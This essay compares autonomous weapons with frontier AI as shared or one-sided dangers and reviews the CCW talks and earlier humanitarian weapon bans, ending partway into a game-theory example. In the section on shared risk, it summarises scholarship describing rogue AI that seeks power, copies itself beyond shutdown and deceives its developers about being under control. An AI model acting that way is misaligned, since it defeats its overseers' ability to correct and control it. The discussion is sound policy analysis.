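# Shared catastrophic risk and humanitarian harm as reasons for states to cooperate on AI

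## Autonomous weapons, frontier AI and who each can harm

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, used for tasks ranging from writing software to planning military logistics. States have discussed limits on both. They have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, but have agreed on no binding rules. Some argue that the great powers should make more progress on frontier AI, because everyone would suffer if it went wrong, including the country that built it.

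If a Chinese drone that hunts tanks developed a targeting fault and began attacking the wrong vehicles, it would endanger the people near it, such as enemy soldiers, civilians and perhaps Chinese troops. Someone in Ohio could ignore it. But if a Chinese laboratory trained an AI system that copied itself onto computers around the world and nobody could shut it down, the person in Ohio would be in as much danger as people in Shanghai. The same would be true if the laboratory were in California. So China and the United States each have a selfish reason to care how carefully the other builds frontier AI, but not much of one to care about the safety of the other's drones.

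The comparison is skewed, though, because it sets a routine fault in autonomous weapons beside the worst failure of frontier AI. Autonomous weapons also endanger the army that fields them, and much of what frontier AI can do would harm only rivals. Whether the danger can bring states together depends on how much of it they share.

### What the words mean

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* quotes Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American scholars of military technology, complaining that some people were calling for regulation or a ban before any such agreement existed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. A supervised weapon goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a fully autonomous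 weapon, no person can watch and intervene in time. Supervised and fully autonomous weapons both count as autonomous under the definition above. Scharre reported that at least 30 countries already had rocket and missile defences with a supervised mode.

He compares two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a flying munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours and dives on an enemy radar when it finds one. Its operator knows the area and the type of target but not which radar it will hit. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, says in its account of the CCW talks that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person makes the targeting decisions, and that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI.

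Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Scharre uses the term more loosely, for any weapon that stops doing what its operator intended, even if it soon crashes without harming anyone. The narrower sense is the one that matters for frontier AI. People worry most about losing control of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks.

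Humanitarian harm is the suffering a weapon causes to the people it is used on or near, most of whom are not the user's own people. A shared risk is a danger that one state's project creates for all states, including the one building it.

"Cooperation" can mean either restraint or risk reduction. Restraint is an agreed limit on what states build, test, deploy or use, such as a ban on weapons that target people. A risk-reduction measure is an agreed hotline, notification or safety practice that lowers the chance of accident without limiting capabilities. A military gives up almost nothing by promising to call before a missile test, but it gives up a weapon if it promises not to build the missile. A danger might therefore be frightening enough to persuade states to adopt risk-reduction measures but not nearly frightening enough to persuade them to accept restraint.

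### Who suffers in each case

"Works as intended" here means that the technology does what the state behind it wants, which may be very unpleasant for somebody else.

| | The state that uses or builds it | Its adversary | Third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon works as intended | Gains; risks fewer of its own soldiers | Loses soldiers and equipment; civilians nearby may die | Mostly unaffected |
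| Misuse of an autonomous weapon | Exposed if armed groups acquire it | Civilians die in deliberate attacks | Exposed if armed groups acquire it |
| Failure of an autonomous weapon | Friendly fire; a war it did not want | Civilian deaths; a war it did not want | Affected if the war spreads |
| Frontier AI works as intended | Gains military and economic strength | Faces cyberattack, coercion and a stronger opponent | May face the same pressure |
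| Misuse of frontier AI by criminals or terrorists | Exposed, above all to a contagious pathogen | Exposed in the same way | Exposed in the same way |
| Failure of frontier AI | Ordinary fault: its own users suffer. Loss of control: exposed | Ordinary fault: mostly unaffected. Loss of control: exposed | Ordinary fault: mostly unaffected. Loss of control: exposed |

The entries don't show how likely or how large each harm is. A stolen password and an engineered pandemic would both be in the row for misuse of frontier AI.

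### Friendly fire

Armies have good reason to fear their own automated weapons. Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down incoming missiles, picked it up on radar. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

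The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists a whole string of contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria were broad enough to match anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when only the threat from Iraq mattered.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.
- The jet's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
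- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

If they had waited, the inquiry found, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Eleven days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In Scharre's account, the battery had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Crews had kept their batteries on standby since the Tornado accident, and the operator now switched this one to "ready". He either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic-fire mode, and it fired. Army investigators could not explain why its missile then homed in on the F/A-18.

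Patriots killed three allied aircrew in two of their 11 engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and a way of operating that didn't suit this war. The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Its automation contributed to the deaths, and the board wanted operators to have more control. The board also called the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage.

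A person approved the shot at the Tornado, and a person switched the other battery to ready, so these are not clear cases of autonomous weapons. They are better evidence that a human check adds little protection once a crew has learned to trust the machine. But Scharre also points out that operators limited the damage because they could see that something was wrong and stop firing. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept making the same mistake, as might every other battery with the same software. The result could be what Scharre calls mass fratricide, since thousands of copies of one program can make an identical error in a way that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to.

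That extrapolates from two accidents, though the arithmetic behind it is sound. Even a weapon that misjudges only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 would misjudge 200 in a campaign with two million encounters.

Friendly fire from advanced air defences still happens. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during the fighting with Iran, according to a US military statement quoted by Schogol (2026) in *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*. All six aircrew survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) compares the losses with those of 2003, but also reports that accounts of the cause differ, with some blaming a Patriot battery and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident can't be counted as a failure of autonomy without knowing what the software did.

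Friendly fire seriously harms the side using autonomous weapons, but it is not a shared risk. If American batteries shoot down American jets, the US Army can rewrite the software, retrain the crews and repair the transponders without consulting Russia or China. An adversary would welcome the problem, and Scharre expects adversaries to try to cause it by hacking autonomous weapons or tricking them into attacking their own side. An army therefore has hardly any reason to sign a treaty on other countries' weapons because of this danger, though it has a strong reason to be careful with its own.

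### Escalation and spread

Unintended escalation is different, because neither side can prevent it alone. Scharre imagines an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis. A commander might well want one there because it reacts quickly and puts no pilot at risk. The drone meets a target that would be legitimate in wartime and fires, though the commander did not intend to start a war. If the other side has autonomous weapons on patrol too, they may fire back before either government knows what happened.

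Stock markets give a rough idea of how competing autonomous weapons could interact. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. The first official report blamed an automated sale that interacted with high-speed trading programs. Later investigators disputed that account, and prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes from the various analyses only that the programs made the crash worse. Competing firms do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how the algorithms will interact, and the same is true of competing armies. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt the fighting in a war.

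Rival states do share this danger from autonomous weapons. It gives them a reason to cooperate mostly on risk reduction, such as hotlines or rules for how machines behave near each other, which they could adopt without giving up any drones.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke wrote a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will cause harm on that scale in the near term, because production limits and costs make swarms uncompetitive with the weapons of mass destruction that states already have. That assessment could change if prices or factory output change. They see much more danger in the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons, where a mistake could help start a nuclear war. A state could reduce that risk by keeping autonomous systems away from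 its nuclear forces, while still using them freely elsewhere.

Autonomous weapons can also spread. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. That would threaten governments everywhere, including those that made the weapons first. Maas and colleagues list some obstacles to this spread: the most advanced military AI needs a lot of computing power and expert knowledge, and copying a rival's technology is harder than it looks. These obstacles do less to slow the spread of crude weapons that attack anything matching a simple sensor reading. Even so, the danger from an armed group with such drones is local, because the group can terrorise a city or assassinate a minister but can't threaten every country at once.

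### What frontier AI does to rivals

Much of frontier AI's value to a state comes from what it lets the state do to others or stop them doing. Maas and colleagues list many military uses, including sifting intelligence, planning, logistics, finding weaknesses in computer networks, early warning, missile defence and the control of vehicles. American scholars have written of a revolution in military affairs, and Chinese commentators expect AI to improve virtually every part of military operations. Horowitz, whom Maas and colleagues quote, more cautiously thought that most uses would be away from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training, though better logistics also give an army an advantage. None of these uses is a shared risk, since better Chinese logistics, for example, would harm only those who have to fight China.

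Cyberattacks work the same way. A state that uses an AI system to find holes in a rival's power grid can patch the same holes at home before it attacks. Malicious code sometimes spreads further than intended and may harm the attacker too, but the attacker chooses the target and expects to gain overall. A state that could switch off a rival's banks or ports might also win concessions through the threat alone.

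*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance. These harms fall largely on a government's own citizens, but the people who decide whether to build the systems may count the result as a benefit. States weigh dangers by what their leaders care about, so a harm that both populations share will not lead two states to cooperate if their leaders don't mind it.

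States usually respond to a rival's better weapons or hackers by acquiring their own. Fear of frontier AI can therefore lead states to compete as easily as to cooperate, depending on which of its risks they fear.

### The part that everyone shares

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues trace catastrophic AI risk to four sources: malicious use, races between states or companies, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue" systems that escape human control. Rogue systems fit the idea of a shared risk best. Hendrycks and his colleagues describe several ways they could arise. A system may pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, for example when a company rewards it for a number that only roughly tracks what people want. Its goals may drift as circumstances change. It may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and it may deceive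 its developers into thinking it is under control.

Losing control of a frontier AI system would hurt everyone, while a runaway weapon hurts only those nearby. Scharre estimates a weapon's potential damage from how dangerous its task is, how fast it acts, how far it can reach, how much ammunition it carries, how many others share the same flaw, and how long it will be before someone can step in. A failing drone can do terrible damage, but only until it runs out of missiles or fuel. Software has no such limit, is easy to copy, and can spread across borders through computer networks. In a true loss of control, nobody can step in. Nobody is aiming the system either, so having built it doesn't protect the builder. Scharre noted in 2016 that a general AI might have the common sense that weapons lack but would bring potentially more serious challenges of its own.

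That reasoning shows who would suffer from a loss of control, but not that one will happen or that it would be catastrophic. A system could escape its developers' control and do no harm beyond the cost of the computing it used. The harm would be shared worldwide only if the system could do serious damage and survive attempts to remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed.

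Uncontrolled spread is the other risk that fits the argument for cooperation well, but only in some cases. An AI company may leak a powerful system by accident, or thieves may take it. If a rival government steals it, that government gains a military advantage, but the theft doesn't create a shared danger. The danger becomes shared when the system reaches people whom no government can deter, and even then it depends on what they do with it. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Chemicals kill more or less where they are released, so the attack posed no physical danger to anyone in Paris. AI could make such attacks easier, though the harm would still be local. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules, and in six hours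 it produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons.

According to figures cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, COVID-19's omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. An engineered disease could spread in the same way, and it would also infect people in the state whose laboratory trained the AI that helped create it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over, though this depends on what assistants will be able to teach.

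They also point out that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, any one of them can cause a disaster, so the least cautious group may determine the outcome for everyone. This matters a great deal for cooperation because, while the US Army could fix the Patriot's software by itself, no state can fix the carelessness of a laboratory in another country by being careful at home.

### A difference of proportion

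Autonomous weapons and frontier AI both pose some dangers that states share and some that fall mainly on others. The shared danger from autonomous weapons comes chiefly from escalation and spread, but most of the harm they do falls on the adversary and on civilians near the fighting, and the state using them can manage much of its own exposure alone. The everyday harms of frontier AI are just as uneven, but the extreme ones would also reach the builder. A government's view of AI will depend on how much weight it gives those extreme harms. Advances in AI will not settle the question, because its military value and its danger are likely to grow together. For example, an AI that is very good at breaking into a rival's networks would also be very hard to contain if it escaped.

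The difference will change what a government does only if it believes that a rival's AI project could do it grave harm even if the rival means none, that its own precautions will not be enough, and that the rival would keep to an agreement that made the harm less likely. It must also care more about reducing that harm than about the advantage it would give up. A government that worries about a rival's accident but still badly wants to be ahead may settle for a hotline or an exchange of safety methods, since these require it to give up little. It will agree to leave a system unbuilt only if it fears the accident more than it values the lead.

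## How humanitarian pressure works, and why it stalled on autonomous weapons

Governments sometimes give up weapons that mainly harm foreigners. Canada and Norway had hardly any landmine victims at home in the 1990s, yet they helped lead an effort that persuaded most governments to ban landmines. Diplomats call this humanitarian disarmament. It works by making governments care about foreign victims, or by embarrassing them into acting as if they cared.

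Campaigners have been trying since 2013 to repeat that success with autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty. One possible reason is that the countries building these weapons don't expect to be their victims, though the same was true of some weapons that states did ban.

### How campaigners turned governments against landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or comes too close, and it stays in the ground when the war ends. Around 1990, surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and aid workers in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan were treating so many people with missing legs that they began to publish what they saw. A widely repeated but rough estimate put the toll at about 26,000 people killed or injured a year.

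In 1992 six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, explains how the campaign changed governments' minds. Armies had treated mines as ordinary equipment, but campaigners turned mines into an international problem by spreading information about the injuries they caused. The campaigners built networks that reached into foreign ministries, hospitals and churches. They also attached their demand to a rule that governments already accepted, a tactic Price calls grafting. The rule requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and a mine can't do that because its victim sets it off.

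The campaigners then made defence ministries explain in public why they needed mines, whereas normally the people who want to ban a weapon have to prove that armies can manage without it. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who had looked at 26 conflicts and found little sign that mines had decided any of them. A month later 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf war, told President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement that a ban would be militarily responsible.

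By now many people felt that a decent government doesn't use mines. Price thinks this stigma drew in many governments that had no strong view on mines but wanted to be counted among the states that had already renounced them.

The CCW's consensus rule kept that feeling from producing a ban. In May 1996 the parties tightened the rules on mines but left them legal. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every willing government to return in December 1997 to sign a ban outside the CCW. Delegates negotiated the text in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay before the main obligations applied, and permission to keep the small mines it scatters around anti-tank mines to protect them. The other delegations refused, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty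 without the United States.

Britain and France joined the mine ban treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out. Campaigners hoped the stigma attached to mines would restrain them too, and it did restrain the United States for a while. American forces hardly used mines in the two decades after the treaty, and in 2014 President Obama renounced them everywhere except the Korean peninsula. President Trump loosened that policy in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid enormous numbers of them.

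The treaty has also lost Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland as members. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, linked their withdrawals to threats from Russia.

The landmine ban still prevented many injuries. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. There is some truth in the objection that the states that joined were mostly those that didn't need mines, although nearly every army had stocked them for decades, and many generals called them essential until they were asked for evidence.

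### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired up to four million of these bomblets by UN estimates, most of them in the last three days, when a ceasefire was in sight. Farmers and children kept finding unexploded ones for years afterward.

The rest of the cluster munitions campaign followed the pattern of the mine ban. After CCW parties failed to agree on a ban in November 2006, Norway announced separate talks, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Britain gave up its remaining stocks during the conference. Four great powers, the United States, Russia, China and India, again stayed out, as did Israel.

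The participating states were careful to write a treaty they could accept. It exempts some shells that carry fewer than ten heavy submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and attack a single target and destroy itself if it fails. Several European armies owned such shells. The exemption therefore protects a weapon that finds its own target, which does not seem to have caused much alarm in 2008. Members may also fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions, though they promise to discourage them from doing so.

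Pressure on countries outside the convention worked best where it had financial effects. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster weapons, announced that it would stop making them and cited the political climate. But the US Army still had large stocks, and in 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, the United States sent it cluster shells. Most American allies that had signed the convention said they disagreed, but the deliveries went ahead. Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

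### The lasers that the major powers did give up

In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus, with the major powers' support, to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They have not managed such a ban on mines, cluster munitions or autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the laser ban, which is the convention's fourth protocol.

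Hardly anyone had been blinded in battle by a laser weapon when states adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers. The ICRC had gathered doctors and military experts to work out what these weapons would do, and the harm was easy to understand because surgeons could do almost nothing for a burned retina. Human Rights Watch publicised American programmes for lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was already advertising a portable one. The ICRC now cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use spreads, and wants them to do the same for autonomous weapons.

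The comparison makes the protocol look slightly more impressive than it was. The protocol bans only laser weapons designed to blind, and it expressly exempts blindness that a lawful laser causes as a side effect. Armies kept the lasers they wanted for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors. The major powers gave up a narrow and unpleasant type of weapon that their own soldiers would have faced if it had spread, and they already had substitutes, such as rifles, that stopped enemy soldiers at least as well.

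### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013, CCW parties asked their chair to call an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which has since done most of the CCW's work on these weapons.

States opposed to a ban on autonomous weapons made their position known early. In 2018, only 26 of the 88 participants in UN talks wanted a full ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel were among those that did not. France and Germany proposed a political declaration on the key role of humans, which Russia was ready to accept, but this also failed.

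In 2019 states agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons. The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one in 2021 made little further progress. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report from the week of the conference, the United States preferred a non-binding text, Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the subject went back to the experts.

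At the end of 2023 the parties gave the experts the new task of writing elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this phrase does not oblige anyone to negotiate a treaty. Progress elsewhere in the convention was no quicker. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

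Supporters of a treaty also took their case to the UN General Assembly, where, as the Arms Control Association explains, a majority is enough. They have won every vote easily:

- In November 2023 the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5. India voted against and China abstained.
- In December 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three.
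- In November 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to 5. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes a request in the text for the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation".
- In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

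Support in the Assembly has hardly changed in three years. It was already near its maximum in 2023, and states give up nothing by voting for a non-binding resolution. The more telling change is that the United States, which was not among the opponents in 2024, has since joined them.

In the meantime, the experts finished their work and adopted a report by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply, and requires control and human judgment in the use of such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) thought that states had significantly weakened it, but also counted a record number of governments in favour of negotiating binding rules.

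The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference did not agree to do so. The Swiss chair explained in The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* that some governments would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

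Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

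### What the objecting governments say

Russia has argued since at least 2018 that the law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that he had heard no convincing case for further limits, and that states should decide for themselves how humans control such weapons. His wording may be slightly off here because it comes from an automatic transcript, partly of interpreters' words, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but the position is clear.

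Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but doubt that it is enough. Before the mine ban, armies kept laying mines despite general law against harming civilians. A commander also has to judge whether an attack will do too much harm to civilians, which is hard when, as with the Harpy, the operator doesn't know exactly which target the weapon will hit. The ICRC therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, as well as those that target people.

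The United States agrees with Russia more on the outcome than on the reasons for it. In September its delegate praised the experts' progress and asked for more time to spell out how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily comparing their practice. In 2018 the American delegation submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. For example, a weapon might recognise civilians that a tired gunner would miss, or deactivate itself if it failed to find its target. Russia also claims that autonomy can reduce harm.

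Autonomous weapons might turn out to be better at sparing civilians, and if so, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But this argument mostly assumes that the weapons work properly. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were also supposed to be precise. A rule requiring testing and predictability would let a government keep a weapon that really was better at sparing civilians, so the argument is much stronger against a ban than against binding rules in general.

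Advisers at home say more readily than delegates in Geneva that rivals would cheat. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to make empty promises and saw no good way to check compliance. India told the September meeting, more diplomatically, that states inhabit "different security realities".

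India also asked states to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies. The landmine campaign relied on stigma, and India would like to rule it out before it takes hold. Russia's procedural complaints have a similar aim. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening day, the Russian delegate accepted the rules for the preparatory meeting on condition that non-governmental groups made no accusations against states, and he described humanitarian concerns in this field as very often invented.

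China's position is less clear. In September it welcomed the experts' report, supported new rules for emerging technologies, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. But in 2018 China defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, as those that cannot be stopped once launched and can learn and expand their own functions. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban based on that definition without giving up anything it is likely to build.

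### Why the talks stalled

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, thought the campaign was partly at fault. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compared it with the campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions and concluded that it had copied a strategy that didn't suit the problem. Mines and cluster munitions are objects that campaigners can show at a press conference, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret. They recommended changing the forum, the message and the kind of rule campaigners sought. In related work, they argued that campaigners should focus less on whether machines can tell civilians from combatants, a problem better technology might fix, and more on the indignity of letting a machine decide to kill a person.

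Later events have tested part of this advice. The experts' 2026 report is built largely around a duty of human control and judgment, which suits the regulation of a function better than a list of banned objects does. The American delegate specifically praised the paragraphs on that duty, but the United States then opposed making any of it binding. A better-designed demand seems to have helped states agree on wording without persuading the main objectors to accept binding rules. Rosert and Sauer could fairly answer that the talks have two more years to run, and that the campaign never properly followed their advice about which forum to use.

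A comparison of the four weapons helps with the other explanations.

| | Victims on record when states took their decision | Value to major militaries | Where states agreed | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Hardly any | Low | CCW, by consensus | All joined |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Thousands every year | Moderate, but high on some borders | Separate talks | All stayed out |
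| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Thousands over several wars | High | Separate talks | All stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Few that anyone can attribute to autonomy | High and probably rising | No binding agreement | US and Russia opposed binding rules; China noncommittal |

The lack of confirmed victims has hurt the campaign. Surgeons can recognize a mine injury, but they can't tell from drone fragments whether a person or a program chose the target, and A News points out that public information often doesn't settle it either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones capable of finding their own targets had attacked fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Campaigners are left warning of future harm, which shames governments less than showing them children injured by mines.

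But victims are neither necessary nor sufficient for major powers to accept a ban. They banned blinding lasers, which had almost no victims. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though mines kill or injure thousands of people a year.

Disputed definitions now look like a weaker explanation than they once did. It is hard to ban something nobody can describe, and governments can use that difficulty as an excuse for years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records Austria's warning in 2025 that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a characterisation, which the American delegate said had long eluded them. If definitions had been the main obstacle, opposition to binding rules should have softened by November, but it didn't,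 at least not in Washington or Moscow. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Italy's delegate described the wording as broad enough to refine later, so the same dispute could return.

Verification is a more serious problem for autonomous weapons than for mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, and a new minefield will eventually expose the government that laid it. A drone that waits for a human decision may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn the first into the second. A government that expected its enemy to cheat might reasonably refuse a ban for that reason alone. Weak verification matters more when the other side could gain more by cheating. The blinding lasers protocol has no inspectors, but the major powers signed it. They could accept the lack of inspectors because a state that cheated would not have gained much.

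The consensus rule only partly explains why the talks stalled. Many campaigners blame it, and UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, complained in 2021 that it let a few states hold the majority hostage. Because of the rule, the CCW produced a mandate to "elaborate" when most of its members wanted to negotiate. But the rule doesn't explain why the objectors object. The United States and Russia also voted no in the General Assembly, where they had no veto and no hope of winning. The CCW was also able to adopt its protocol on blinding lasers under the same rule.

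Supporters could also leave the talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did. They have about 100 governments, a set of agreed elements to start from, and campaigners urging them on. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group of experts, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. Yet in September South Africa, which wants binding negotiations, advised against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all major states in the process. Supporters of the mine ban had less reason to hesitate, because a country that cleared its own minefields saved its own farmers whether or not Russia joined. Renouncing autonomous weapons saves no one at home and could leave a country facing a neighbour that has kept them. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also sought a treaty without the great powers, and no nuclear-armed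 state has joined the ban they won in 2017.

Military value is the remaining explanation, and it fits the record best. The great powers gave up the one weapon on the list that they barely wanted and kept the ones they thought they might need. Opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons comes from states that lead in developing them. According to WFTV's version of the Associated Press report, Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop high-tech weapons. Military value also underlies several of the other explanations, because it makes cheating worthwhile and gives a government a reason to use its veto.

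A government that badly wants a weapon won't necessarily oppose rules for it. Ukraine depends on drones more than almost any other country and has a strong incentive to make them autonomous, since Russian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) places it among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. Perhaps Ukraine expects that a protocol wouldn't restrict its drones, wants to align with its European supporters, or thinks Russia will block the protocol anyway.

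### How much the distribution of harm explains

Autonomous weapons mostly hurt people outside the country that uses them, which is why a campaign was needed. If Russian leaders expected Russian drones to kill large numbers of Russians, they would address the problem without Austria having to raise it.

It explains much less about which campaigns succeed. As with autonomous weapons, a country that used mines or cluster munitions abroad could leave most of the suffering there, but willing states still banned them. The great powers refused those bans but accepted the one on blinding lasers. The threat of enemy lasers to their own soldiers may have helped, but those soldiers had at least as much to fear from enemy mines. The United States lost a great many soldiers to mines and booby traps in Vietnam and still did not join the Mine Ban Treaty.

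The distribution of harm also cannot explain why the American vote changed, because the people likely to suffer from autonomous weapons were the same in October 2026 as in December 2024. Between those dates, the United States got a new administration, and the resolutions moved from asking for discussion to calling for negotiations.

Finland is the most awkward case for anyone who expects states to give up weapons that endanger their own people. A country that lays mines to stop an invasion lays them on its own soil, where its people may later step on them. Finland accepted the mine ban in 2012, when an invasion seemed remote, but left after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine because it decided it needed mines again. The danger to Finnish farmers had not changed, but it was now outweighed by the growing danger from Russia.

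Finland can fence its minefields, map them and clear them after a war, so the harm it accepted was fairly small. So is the harm to an army that loses a few aircraft to its own air defences. Harm on that scale clearly doesn't persuade a government to give up a weapon it thinks it needs. A government might decide differently if a weapon threatened to kill a large part of its own population, but none of these four weapons does, so the history of humanitarian disarmament can't settle whether it would. That history does show that neither thousands of foreign casualties a year nor a moderate danger to their own side was enough to make the great powers sign treaties against weapons they valued.

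## How a shared danger changes a state's choice

The great powers kept landmines, which had killed many of their own soldiers, because they thought the weapon was worth those losses. A larger danger might have changed their minds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to calculate how much larger the danger would have to be.

### A weapon that harms only the other side

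Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers are invented and only show how the reasoning works. Each cell gives the first state's payoff and then the second's.

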